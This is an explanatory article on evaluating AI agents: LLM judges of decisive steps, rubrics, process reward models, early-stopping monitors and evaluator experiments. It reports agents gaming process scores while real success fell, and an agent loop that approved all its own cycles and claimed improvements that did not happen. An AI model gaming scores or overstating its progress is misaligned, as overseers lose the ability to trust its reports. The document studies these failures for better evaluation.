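One of the runs, on the plotting library matplotlib, suggests why the judges missed the decisive step. At step 6 the agent searched for a file and began looking at the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did, though a file search does not look like a mistake. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first change to the code, and the agent was usually reading at that step. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, but 31%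 of the judges' marks fell on edits, where a wrong idea becomes visible.

Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at points chosen from the measured chances would raise its success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting it where a judge had marked a mistake would lower the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. One reason is that both GPT-6 judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting a run that is about to succeed puts the success at risk. When the researchers actually restarted the agent 240 times at points chosen from the measured chances, it succeeded in 39% of these attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

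The figure of 7 in 188 makes the judges look worse than they are. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chances fell gradually over many steps, so no single step deserved most of the blame. When the researchers tested their own method on simulated repeats of the data, it picked out the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. A more forgiving measure is the share of the total loss in the agent's chances that occurred within one step of the marked step. The best judges captured 16% of the loss, while a random choice would capture 4%. A software engineer who read some of the same runs had similar trouble. The researchers checked ten of the steps the engineer marked, and the agent's chances did not fall at five of them.

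*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators mix up three questions: what the agent will do next, how uncertain the task's result is, and whether a particular step changed the result. The study covers 499 tasks in which an agent had to find the files a bug fix would need to change.

The agent's next action was fairly predictable. When it moved to something it had not yet visited, three guesses based on its latest tool output included the right one 33% of the time, compared with 6% for three guesses based on a map of how the program's files depend on each other. Uncertainty about the result depended mainly on the task. Some tasks gave variable results wherever the researchers restarted the agent, and others gave nearly the same result every time, but the position of the step made no clear difference. He and colleagues also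 estimated the effects of 190 single steps by replaying the runs, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

That null result does not contradict the drops that Shen and colleagues measured. The study by He and colleagues used eight replays at each point, enough to detect only a large effect, and was not limited to tasks where success was uncertain. Both studies indicate that measuring the effect of one step is possible in principle but expensive, and few developers will pay for hundreds of replays to diagnose one failure.

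He and colleagues also found that hindsight changes a judge's answer. They varied only whether the judge could see what happened after the step it was marking. When it could see the later steps, the judge blamed a later step in 59 of 70 runs and the same step in 10. The average shift was more than half the length of the run. Two other judges shifted in the same direction on a smaller set. The judge with the full record put 90% of its marks on steps that touched or revealed one of the correct files, although only 41% of all steps did so. This shows that the judge was finding relevant steps, but not that those steps changed the result.

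Judges do far better when they are scored against people's opinions of each step. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful, and two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. The best of 20 models matched the human verdict on the first error in 65.8% of trajectories, counting cases where both found none. Nobody replayed these runs, so the labels show only which steps look wrong to a careful reader. Given the results of Shen and colleagues, it would be unwise to assume that those steps caused the failures.

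The labels also show that averaging marks over steps can reward an agent for quitting. The smallest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had less time to make mistakes.

Marks on steps can still help choose between attempts. Fan and colleagues had models pick one of eight attempts at the same research question. Each model first selected the attempts it judged successful, then used its own step marks to choose among them. This raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.2% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek's V3.2, and the other four models also improved. Yan and colleagues saw almost no gain from choosing among attempts, but they compared against a forecast that already used the visible result and the cost.

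### Rubrics for work without a hidden answer

Much work has no sealed outcome to calculate. No program can determine how closely a web page follows a design or how clear a teaching video is. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) gives agents tasks of this kind, asking them to turn Figma design files into working web pages and to make videos and presentations from source documents.

To help judge the web pages, four experienced engineers wrote down how the work should proceed. For example, an agent should inspect the design before coding and define its colours and fonts before building components. The agents received these instructions, and the judges received a rubric based on them, which listed the criteria and described what earns each mark. The engineers chose criteria that a reader can verify in the trajectory, such as whether a file of colours existed before the first component.

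Three judges from different companies then marked the same 92 runs. Gupta and Chandwani used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the judges agreed. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, two graders who each pass half of all runs would agree on about half of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The version used here also gives partial credit for marks that are close. The judges reached 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by the engineers. The engineers' expert knowledge is a plausible explanation for the difference, though having half as many rubrics to apply may also have helped.

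*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with rubrics written by a model. The model tends to invent requirements that the user never stated. Its criteria overlap, so the agent loses marks several times for one early mistake. When the model writes and applies the rubric in a single request, it fits the criteria to whatever the agent did. The researchers therefore had the model write the rubric before it saw the trajectory. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of their system's improvement in agreement with people.

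They also score process separately from outcome. An agent that finds the right product but cannot buy it because the shop requires a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. This is fair to the agent, but it means an agent can get a perfect process score even when the customer gets nothing. In their tests, the finished system agreed with human labels about as often as people agreed with each other.

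Agreement of this kind is useful, because a rubric that two graders cannot apply in the same way is unlikely to measure anything. But graders can agree and still be wrong. Suppose three judges prefer insurance forms that cite many regulations, while the insurers' staff never read the citations. The judges will agree closely on which forms are best, but their marks will not predict which forms the insurers refuse. A rubric can make this worse, because the easiest way to raise agreement is to ask about things that are easy to see, whether or not they affect the outcome.

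In experiments that measured the outcome, some judges gave consistent answers that were poor guides to it. The 14-billion-parameter judge in the study of software tests gave much the same marks on three repeat gradings, with a reliability of 0.88, but its marks did not detectably improve the forecast. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of the 57 runs that Shen and colleagues showed them, but for each judge, about two-thirds of the steps it marked in failed runs had done the agent no harm. Two models from one developer probably share much of their training, so using one to check the other adds little.

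LH-Bench has no outcome of this sort, but one expert compared 135 pairs of finished web pages without knowing which agent had made them or how the LLM judges had marked them. On individual runs, kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.08 for the finished page and 0.06 for the process. For two graders who each pass half the runs, a kappa of 0.08 would mean agreeing on 54% of them. The expert and the judges did agree that Google's Gemini CLI was the weakest of the three main agents, behind OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The rubric scores may therefore be good enough to compare systems over many runs, even if they are a poor guide to the quality of any one page. With only one expert, though, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was personal taste.

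Of the four expert criteria, the judges agreed most on whether the agent had checked its build, with a kappa of 0.67. Gemini CLI scored highest on that criterion, but the expert liked its pages least. This pattern is consistent with the judges agreeing on something easy to observe that had little to do with quality, though three agents are too few to prove anything.

An evaluator who doesn't have the outcome can test the rubric on similar work whose outcome is known. In the study of software tests, the mark for specificity (whether the test targeted this bug in particular) predicted the sealed outcome with an AUC of 0.753, better than the average of all five marks. The mark for recovering from mistakes had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing. Its average was 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, so nearly every run received the lowest mark. Two graders would easily agree on this mark, and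 only comparing it with the outcome shows that it was useless here.

### Training an agent to raise its score

A process score that predicts success can stop predicting it once developers train an agent on that score. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) documents this in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands to do household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet.

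The agent first played thousands of games. For each action it took in a given situation, Choudhury calculated how often the games that included that step ended in success, counting later successes for less. Choudhury then trained a second model, the scorer, to predict this number, and trained the agent to choose actions that the scorer rated highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The cycle then repeated with new games and a new scorer.

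Over three cycles, this raised the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters from 64.9% to 88.1%, higher than that of much larger commercial models of the time that had no such training. But in an experiment with a scorer trained on 10,000 games, success peaked at 82% and, after 400 training steps, began to fall towards 70%. The process score kept rising throughout, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the agent was still improving.

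The scorer was trained on games played by an earlier version of the agent. As training changed the agent, it reached situations that those games did not cover, where the scorer's estimates were unreliable. Some estimates were too high, and training pushed the agent towards the situations that received them. The comparability problem from online experiments is more severe here, because training pushes the agent towards situations where the old relationship fails. Building a new scorer from the current agent's games reduces the problem, but requires knowing how those games ended.

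Choudhury also tried to detect the decline without measuring success, by training several scorers on different parts of the data and looking for disagreement between them when the agent reached unfamiliar situations. All their scores kept rising together, so agreement was again misleading. Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem reliably without checking the success rate.

The same thing happened in October 2026 with a larger model and a different kind of scorer. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. One LLM judge marked each step of the process, while automatic checks and a different judge scored the finished edit. Early in training, the process marks improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent began to reason at excessive length and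 repeat tool calls. Its process marks kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the process marks only early in training. The marks had full weight for the first 20 rounds and were reduced to nothing over the next 10, leaving the last 20 to train on outcomes alone. The agent's final score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 when trained on outcomes throughout and 0.284 before any training. Most of the benefit came on the longest task, adding sound and transitions to a rough edit, which took more than sixty turns on average. Since a judge supplied part of the outcome score, some of the improvement may reflect that judge's tastes.

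An agent trained without any outcomes can score highly while getting almost everything wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on competition mathematics using process scores alone. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. Mathematics has an answer key that exposes this failure. A developer who trained the hospital's agent on a process score would see the same rise, but would have to wait for a year of insurers' decisions to learn whether the agent's work had improved.

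## Measuring progress over stretches of a run

Partway through a long run, an evaluator often has to decide whether to let the agent continue. The hospital group might face this choice on day twelve of thirty. A good window-based progress measure could save a lot of money here. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 computing tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or speeding up a database. For each of the 15 models they tested, at least 83% of the spending went on tasks the model never solved. The third hour was the most expensive because the model rereads a longer history at every step. That hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions.

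### Repetition, recent change and best so far

The crudest measure counts how often an agent repeats the same action. If the hospital's agent has sent the same login request five times and received the same error each time, it is probably stuck. This measure requires no score or data from past runs. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, runs with long streaks of one repeated command tended to score lower than other runs on the same task. But among the 800 runs that used all three hours and still failed, the streaks did not reliably indicate which runs had made more progress.

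Models also differ in how much they repeat themselves. In the first 40 steps, half the commands from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Sol had the second-highest score of the 15 models. Repetition can be sensible, as when a programmer reruns a test after each change. A limit on repetition that suits one model could therefore stop another in the middle of useful work.

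If an outside check can score unfinished work, for example by counting the tests that pass, the evaluator can measure how much that score changed over the last *k* steps. A simple rule is to stop the run when the score has not risen over those steps. A score that the agent gives itself is weaker evidence, because the agent may misjudge its own work.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the scores after seven successive steps are 0, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 45. After the sixth step the score is 20, the same as three steps earlier, so the rule stops the run one step before the score would have reached 45. The agent may have spent the flat steps finding the cause of a fault, and the tests would not reflect that work until the fault was fixed. Setting *k* to 4 would have let this run continue, because the rule would have compared the score after the sixth step with the earlier score of 10. But every hopeless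 run would also last a step longer, and if the score had stayed flat for one more step, the rule would still have stopped this run too early.

Late gains are common. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* graded each run every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1, counting a score of at least 0.95 as a solution. Of 693 runs, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half-hour, and 60 first reached 0.95 after that point. After the first hour, 181 runs gained more than 0.05, and 38 first reached 0.95.

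The choice between minutes and steps also matters. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth among the 15 models instead of fourth. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but each step took more than two minutes. A window measured in minutes would make this slow model look stuck.

The highest score reached so far is a steadier measure because temporary setbacks do not lower it, but neither do permanent ones. If the scores are 0, 30, 50, 40 and 25, the highest so far remains 50, although the final state is worth 25. That is the right figure if the agent kept a copy of the version that scored 50 and submits it. If the client receives the work in its final state, the measure does not show that it lost half its value. Such losses are less common than late gains. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 65 runs ended more than 0.05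 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by measuring discovery and preservation separately. The study covered 756 runs in which seven models worked on 36 engineering and research tasks. Each new version was saved and scored by an automatic grader. The discovery measure converts all runs to a common length and summarises the best score so far over the early, middle and late parts. A run that reaches a score of 50 early therefore scores higher on this measure than one that reaches 50 at the end, and a later drop does not reduce the result.

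The preservation measure has two components, retention and recovery. Retention compares the final score with the highest score, and recovery reflects how much of each loss the agent regained and how quickly. In the example that ends at 25, the agent retained half of its best score and recovered nothing.

GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same final scores (0.663 and 0.652) and identical discovery scores (0.555), but they made their progress at different times. Gemini's first scored version reached 84% of its eventual best score, while GPT-5.5's reached 45%. After that, GPT-5.5 gained 47% of the points still available and Gemini gained 17%. An evaluator would therefore prefer Gemini when looking at an early window and GPT-5.5 when looking at a later one.

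An agent that makes few attempts can earn a misleadingly high preservation score. Gemini's score was high, at 0.920, but its runs averaged only 2.5 scored versions, so it had few chances to have a setback. When it did have one, it earned the lowest recovery credit of the seven models. *Beyond Final Scores* bases the preservation score on retention alone in runs without a setback, so an agent can score well without showing that it can recover.

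### Learning which windows precede failure

All these scores need a grader that can mark unfinished work, but training a classifier on past runs requires only their final results. *StopLoss*, published in October 2026, cut runs by GPT models on 4,867 programming tasks into 61,315 windows of up to three steps. It labeled every window from a failed run "abort". In successful runs, it labeled windows from the last two steps "deliver" and earlier ones "continue".

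The developers fine-tuned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these labels. The failure score is the probability of "abort" among the three labels, averaged over the five copies. At step 5, the AUC for telling future failures from future successes on SWE-bench Verified was 0.494 before training and 0.642 after.

The monitor checks a run after steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it as soon as the failure score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers took 90 successful runs kept out of training and recorded the highest failure score in each. They used the highest score because reaching the threshold once is enough to stop a run. They wanted to stop no more than 5% of successful runs, which allows four of the 90, so they set the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these 90 scores.

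The researchers then replayed finished runs by two models and calculated which ones the monitor would have stopped. Because these runs had finished, the researchers knew how each one ended, which nobody learns when a monitor stops a live run.

| Test and model | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
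| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

On SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 27.8% of the successful runs, more than five times the target. The AUC was almost the same as on SWE-bench Verified, so the monitor still ranked runs about as well. One likely reason for the extra stops is that successful runs were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13. A 16-step run is checked four times and a 13-step run three times, and each check is another chance to cross the threshold. The failure scores of successful runs may also have shifted upward on the new tasks.

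Of the 70 runs the monitor stopped in this test, 40 (57%) would have succeeded. The success rate of all the runs was 68%, so the monitor was only a little better than chance at choosing which runs to stop. Cost per success still fell, because total spending dropped by about 45% and successes by only 28%. The stopped runs were a third of the total but must have accounted for at least 45% of the spending. A simple step limit would also cut off the most expensive runs and might have saved much of the same money.

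The developers give a condition for when stopping lowers the cost per success. Let *g* be the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successes lost. Stopping multiplies the cost per success by (1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*), which is below 1 only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*.

A better predictor can still lose money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, used as an LLM judge on the same windows, had the highest AUC in the study, 0.747, on Claude Sonnet's runs on SWE-bench Verified. It avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Each success therefore cost about 35% more, since (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.35. By comparison, a check by the small monitor costs about $0.00024.

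Cost per success, though, doesn't account for what a success is worth. GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified cost about seven cents each, so few developers would give up a working repair to save part of that. They might if each run cost hundreds of dollars.

The monitor's mistakes show that a short window may not reveal how a run will end. In one run on scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the agent was repeatedly trying to recover from a frozen terminal at step 20. The failure score was 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876, but the agent went on to solve the task. In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent reported that its own tests had passed and that it was ready to finish. The failure score never rose above 0.550, but the repair failed.

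### Tests on new agents and tasks

The *StopLoss* monitor had not been trained on SWE-bench tasks or on runs from Claude Sonnet, since all its training runs came from GPT models. The signs of failure it had learned only partly predicted failure in the new setting. At step 8 on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.627 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.578 for Claude. The developers had used successful Claude runs to set a separate threshold for Claude, but changing the threshold cannot improve how the monitor ranks runs. The monitor stopped none of Claude's runs on SWE-bench Verified, so it only added its own cost.

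A related method predicts success as well as failure. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) aimed to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run once its result was clear and recording the predicted result. They trained two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, on more than 21,000 past runs from three benchmarks. The classifiers use the whole run so far as well as the latest step. Their inputs include counts of repeated actions, the number of steps since the last edit, error messages, and the text of the agent's actions. For SWE-bench Verified, they also include the overlap between the agent's work and the known correct fix.

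Shi and colleagues tested the classifiers on each agent in turn after training them on all the others. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers stopped 35% of runs early, which saved 26% of all steps, and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of the stopped runs. An agent's measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same. Leaving out the known fix barely reduced the savings, but leaving out the measures of behaviour reduced them to 16% of steps.

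The classifiers transferred less well to a new harness than to a new model. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues removed from training every run that shared the tested agent's model, and then separately every run that shared its harness. At the thresholds they chose, predictions of success were right 82.7% of the time for a new model and 69.0% for a new harness. The share of steps saved was 25.4% for a new model and 17.7% for a new harness. The harness affects how a run proceeds, such as how often the agent reads before it edits, so changing it alters the behaviour that the classifiers learned from. Predictions of failure were more accurate, with about nine in ten correct in both cases.

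The small average error can also hide larger individual errors. In the new-model test, the method scored Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands harness 4.6 points too low on TerminalBench, enough to drop it one place. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to compare versions during development and using complete runs for published scores. The method cannot be used on a new benchmark, because there are no past runs to train on.

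Early prediction can also help choose between several attempts at one task. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, an LLM judge compared unfinished attempts after the same number of steps, which avoids its bias toward longer runs. The researchers improved the judge with lessons from past runs. When the judge had misranked more than half the pairs of attempts at a task, a stronger model wrote a lesson about which evidence to trust. The researchers kept the lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking.

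They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, using eight attempts per task. Choosing an attempt at random solved 58.6% of the tasks, and a perfect choice would have solved 76.2%. Letting the judge choose after looking at up to 60 steps of each attempt solved 67.6%, about half of the possible gain. The researchers noticed that agents often correct small errors but rarely abandon a mistaken idea about the cause of a bug. This would explain why early steps are informative and fits the finding by Shen and colleagues that the decisive step usually came no later than the first edit.

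Lessons transferred better from the stronger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to Nemotron than the other way around. On 100 tasks, lessons from Qwen's runs helped Nemotron solve one or two percentage points more than its own lessons did, while Nemotron's lessons lowered Qwen's solve rate by five to seven points.

The same researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on runs cut off at step 40. The judge scored these runs using criteria that a stronger model had written from past runs with known results. The judge's ranking agreed with the final tests on only 60.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, the trained model solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete runs and their test results, and its training used 53% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). The reduction in tokens is clearer than the improvement in performance, because the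 reported uncertainty does not cover how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The hospital group's main obstacle is that it needs past results. *StopLoss* used 90 successful runs just to set its threshold, after training on thousands of tasks. The hospital would have to wait a year to label each run as a success or a failure, and by then it would probably be using a different model or harness. It could label runs sooner by whether the new forms pass an insurer's format check, but the classifier would then predict whether forms pass that check, which may have little to do with refusals.

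### Rewarding progress during training

Developers can also use progress to train an agent. In a common method, they have the agent attempt the same task several times, give each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and reinforce the attempts that scored above average. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, and the agent learns nothing from the task.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for partial completion. Its tasks have automatic checks on the final state. In one task, the agent must move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others, which gives three checks. *ProCredit* runs the checks after every turn and defines progress, Φ, as the share that pass. The reward for turn *t* is c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where c is 0.5. An agent that undoes earlier work loses the reward it received for that work, so it cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly breaking and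 repairing the same thing.

The scores for all the turns add up to R + c(Φ_T − Φ₀), where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Φ_T and Φ₀ are progress at the end and at the start. In these tasks, Φ₀ is 0. With c = 0.5, an attempt that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that completes two of the three changes scores 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.33, and one that completes all three scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

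Ma and colleagues prove that this score is always higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one, since a success gets 1.5 here and a failure at most 0.5. They also prove that if the task is solvable, adding the progress credit does not change which policies (ways of choosing actions) are optimal, because a policy that always succeeds gets 1.5 every time and one that sometimes fails must average less.

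The proof covers only the best possible policies. Training mostly involves imperfect ones, and the progress credit can change how they rank. Suppose a cautious policy always passes 90% of the checks but never succeeds, while a bold one succeeds a fifth of the time and otherwise passes no checks. The cautious policy averages 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the bold one 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.30, so the progress credit favours the policy that never succeeds. A smaller c would reduce this risk but also weaken the signal from failed attempts. The proof also defines success by the checks, so it offers no protection if they omit something the user wants.

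Ma and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. A model with 4 billion parameters completed 66.3% of the test tasks when trained on success alone, and 65.4% when each attempt's score also included its final progress. It completed 71.5% when each turn was credited for the progress made from that turn on. The gain therefore came from showing the model which turns had moved the task forward. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the method scored 78.7%, compared with 78.5% for the best method that used success alone. The difference was probably small because a stronger model fails less often, which leaves less for partial credit to add.

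They also tried reducing a turn's credit by 5% for each later turn before a reward arrived. This lowered the success rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the penalty, the models learned to finish in fewer turns, and their success fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

In *ProCredit*, the checks used for the progress score also determine success. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) measures progress and success separately. In its system, one model decides what to investigate next and an agent carries out the investigation. During research, the system receives a proxy score for the quality of its current work. The final evaluation runs only after the system submits its result, and the system never sees it while working.

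The proxy reward is the increase in the best score so far. Scores of 0, 30, 50, 40 and 25 would give rewards of 30, 20, 0 and 0, a total of 50, even if the system submitted the version that scored 25. *ProCredit* would count only the final 25. The system stores its work in a repository that keeps old versions, so it can return to the one that scored 50. The proxy reward does not penalise it for failing to do so, and only the final evaluation would reveal the mistake.

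Samanta and colleagues also train a model to forecast how much further the best score will rise, which addresses the problem of flat stretches. In the run that stayed at 20 for four steps before jumping to 45, recent progress was zero during the flat stretch, but 25 points of improvement were still to come. A failed experiment can raise the forecast if it rules out a wrong explanation. The model learns from completed research runs, so it also needs past results, though these are proxy scores.

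Training on the proxy rewards improved performance on the final evaluation in all four settings that Samanta and colleagues tried: finding equations that fit data, discovering physical laws, working out cause and effect in networks, and designing small neural networks. The result was better than in Choudhury's household game, where the process score kept rising after success had begun to fall, possibly because Samanta's proxy measured the quality of the work itself, while Choudhury's scorer estimated the value of each action from earlier games. Samanta and colleagues could also run the final evaluation in each setting to check that higher proxy rewards still went with better final results. In drug research, one of their intended uses, the final evaluation could require experiments in living organisms, so a developer could probably check only a few submissions.

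## An agent loop that judged its own progress

An agent ran a consumer web service for about six weeks, in 61 cycles of planning and work. At the end of a cycle, the same system read its own transcript and decided whether it had made progress. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. During that time, visits, signups, payments and search listings all stayed flat or at zero.

A cycle counted as progress if it produced a new analysis. When the agent noticed that the service was stagnating, that counted as a new analysis, so the cycle passed. The operators later had a separate program check the outside measures and reject cycles that neither moved those measures nor released anything. Over the next few cycles, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes.

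This single case cannot show what caused the stagnation. There was no second service for comparison, and many services fail to attract users even when they are run well. The operators also changed the evaluator and the definition of progress at the same time, so either could have caused the agent's change in behaviour.

### Three ways to approve a change

The case prompted a controlled experiment, reported in July 2026. The researchers gave an agent a small website and asked it to get more visitors to sign up. It could edit the landing page, the registration steps and the marketing text. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, which went live if the evaluator accepted it. Otherwise the site returned to its previous version and the agent was told why. The researchers varied only the evaluator, keeping the agent, its tools, the task and the limit of six cycles the same.

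The true outcome, hidden from the agent, was how many simulated visitors signed up. A program measured four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the page size, the number of registration steps and the text length. A formula turned these features into each visitor's chance of signing up. The program used the same visitors and random draws in every cycle, so signups could change only if the site did. The agent ran on a network with no route to the simulation, which the researchers confirmed before every run.

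They compared three arrangements, with three runs of each:

- **Self-approval.** The evaluator accepted any change that the agent had made and justified.
- **A strong judge.** A more capable model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
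- **Measurement.** The evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose, and it told the agent the numbers.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed level or fell in 30 of them (56%). Its claims were therefore useless for telling good changes from bad ones. Self-approval didn't include a critical review, though, and an agent asked to look for faults in its own change might have done better.

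One self-approved run shows how harmful changes accumulated. The site began with 33 signups. The agent removed two registration steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped email verification, which raised signups to 47, then 95, then 104. It then added reassuring text near the button, an email box and a customer testimonial. Each addition follows standard advice for such pages, but together they lowered signups to 91.

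The table adds up the three runs of each arrangement. The last two columns are average signups, from a starting average of 33.3.

| Who approved changes | Accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a gain | Best live version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measurement | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The measurement evaluator could accept a change only if signups rose, so its zero was guaranteed and its final version had to be its best. The experiment could only show how often the other evaluators went wrong.

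The strong judge accepted nine changes, and four of them (44%) lowered signups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements (38%). A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would accept at least five of the eight improvements about a third of the time. The experiment therefore had too few cycles to show that the judge was better than chance, or to measure its error rates precisely.

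The judge's stated reasons were sensible. It accepted a redesigned top section with a list of benefits on the grounds that the page would become easier to use, but signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, citing possible broken links. Its third mistaken rejection was the removal of email verification, on the grounds that this would only add unverified signups. Many site owners would agree with that decision. The simulation counted every signup equally, and signups were only a proxy for customers, so the change scored well even though a real business might regret it.

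### Success that the judge could read

The researchers also tried a task whose success anyone could check by reading the site. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three registration steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The strong judge accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the rest, so judging worked as well as measuring. Under self-approval, half the accepted changes still achieved nothing.

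In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the changes the judge accepted had achieved nothing. The researchers had been truncating the judge's input, and the errors disappeared once it received the full text and the list of edits.

They conclude that the judge did poorly on the signup task because of where the evidence of success lay, and that an evaluator needs access to the world more than it needs better judgment. However, the judge also had the scoring rule on the second task, while on the signup task it could have worked out all four features from the files but did not know how much each one mattered to visitors. Anyone with the formula could have judged every change correctly without counting any signups. The judge lacked knowledge of how visitors respond, and measuring each new change is only one way to get that knowledge.

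The experiment also tested only one strong judge. Without a range of weaker and stronger judges, it can't show how much judge quality matters.

In a further variant, the evaluator still accepted only changes that raised signups, but it told the agent only "accept" or "reject", without the measured numbers. The three runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 signups, an average of 110.0. The three earlier runs in which the agent also saw the numbers ended at 130, 117 and 92, an average of 113.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping harmful changes off the live site, though three runs of each variant are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the numbers.

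### Simulated visitors and real ones

One objection is that the formula was bound to make the judge look bad. A testimonial could only lose signups, because it made the page longer and the formula gave no credit for trust. If the researchers had given testimonials a positive weight, some of the judge's mistakes would have become correct decisions. They accept that the size of the gap depends on their formula, but defend its general shape by pointing to real online experiments, in which most ideas that experts find plausible have no effect or do harm.

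Evidence from real visitors supports them on this point. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had a language model compare screenshots of two versions of a web page and pick which had won a real A/B test. Over 330 tests, the kappa between its picks and the actual winners was 0.141, barely above chance. On the 150 tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.108, and the uncertainty range included zero. A model costing 2.8 times as much did no better. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running such tests were right 48.5% of the time on a balanced set of 50, although they agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.53). Dooskin's company sells automated predictions of this kind, so it had little reason to publish weak results unless they were true. The judge in this study saw less than the one in the signup experiment, which could read the code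 and the list of edits.

Real visitors would also make measurement much harder. Suppose 2,000 new people see each version of a page and 5% of them sign up. Even if the versions were identical, the difference in signups would have a standard deviation of about 14. The late losses in the self-approved run were only 6, 1 and 6. An evaluator that accepted any rise would approve a change that truly reduces signups by 6 about a third of the time. Making that error less often would require more visitors or a longer wait, whereas the simulation's results were instant and free of noise.

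A loop that waited for the hospital's annual refusal rate could revise the forms only once a year. It could instead use insurers' first decisions, which arrive after a few weeks, but those would again be a proxy.

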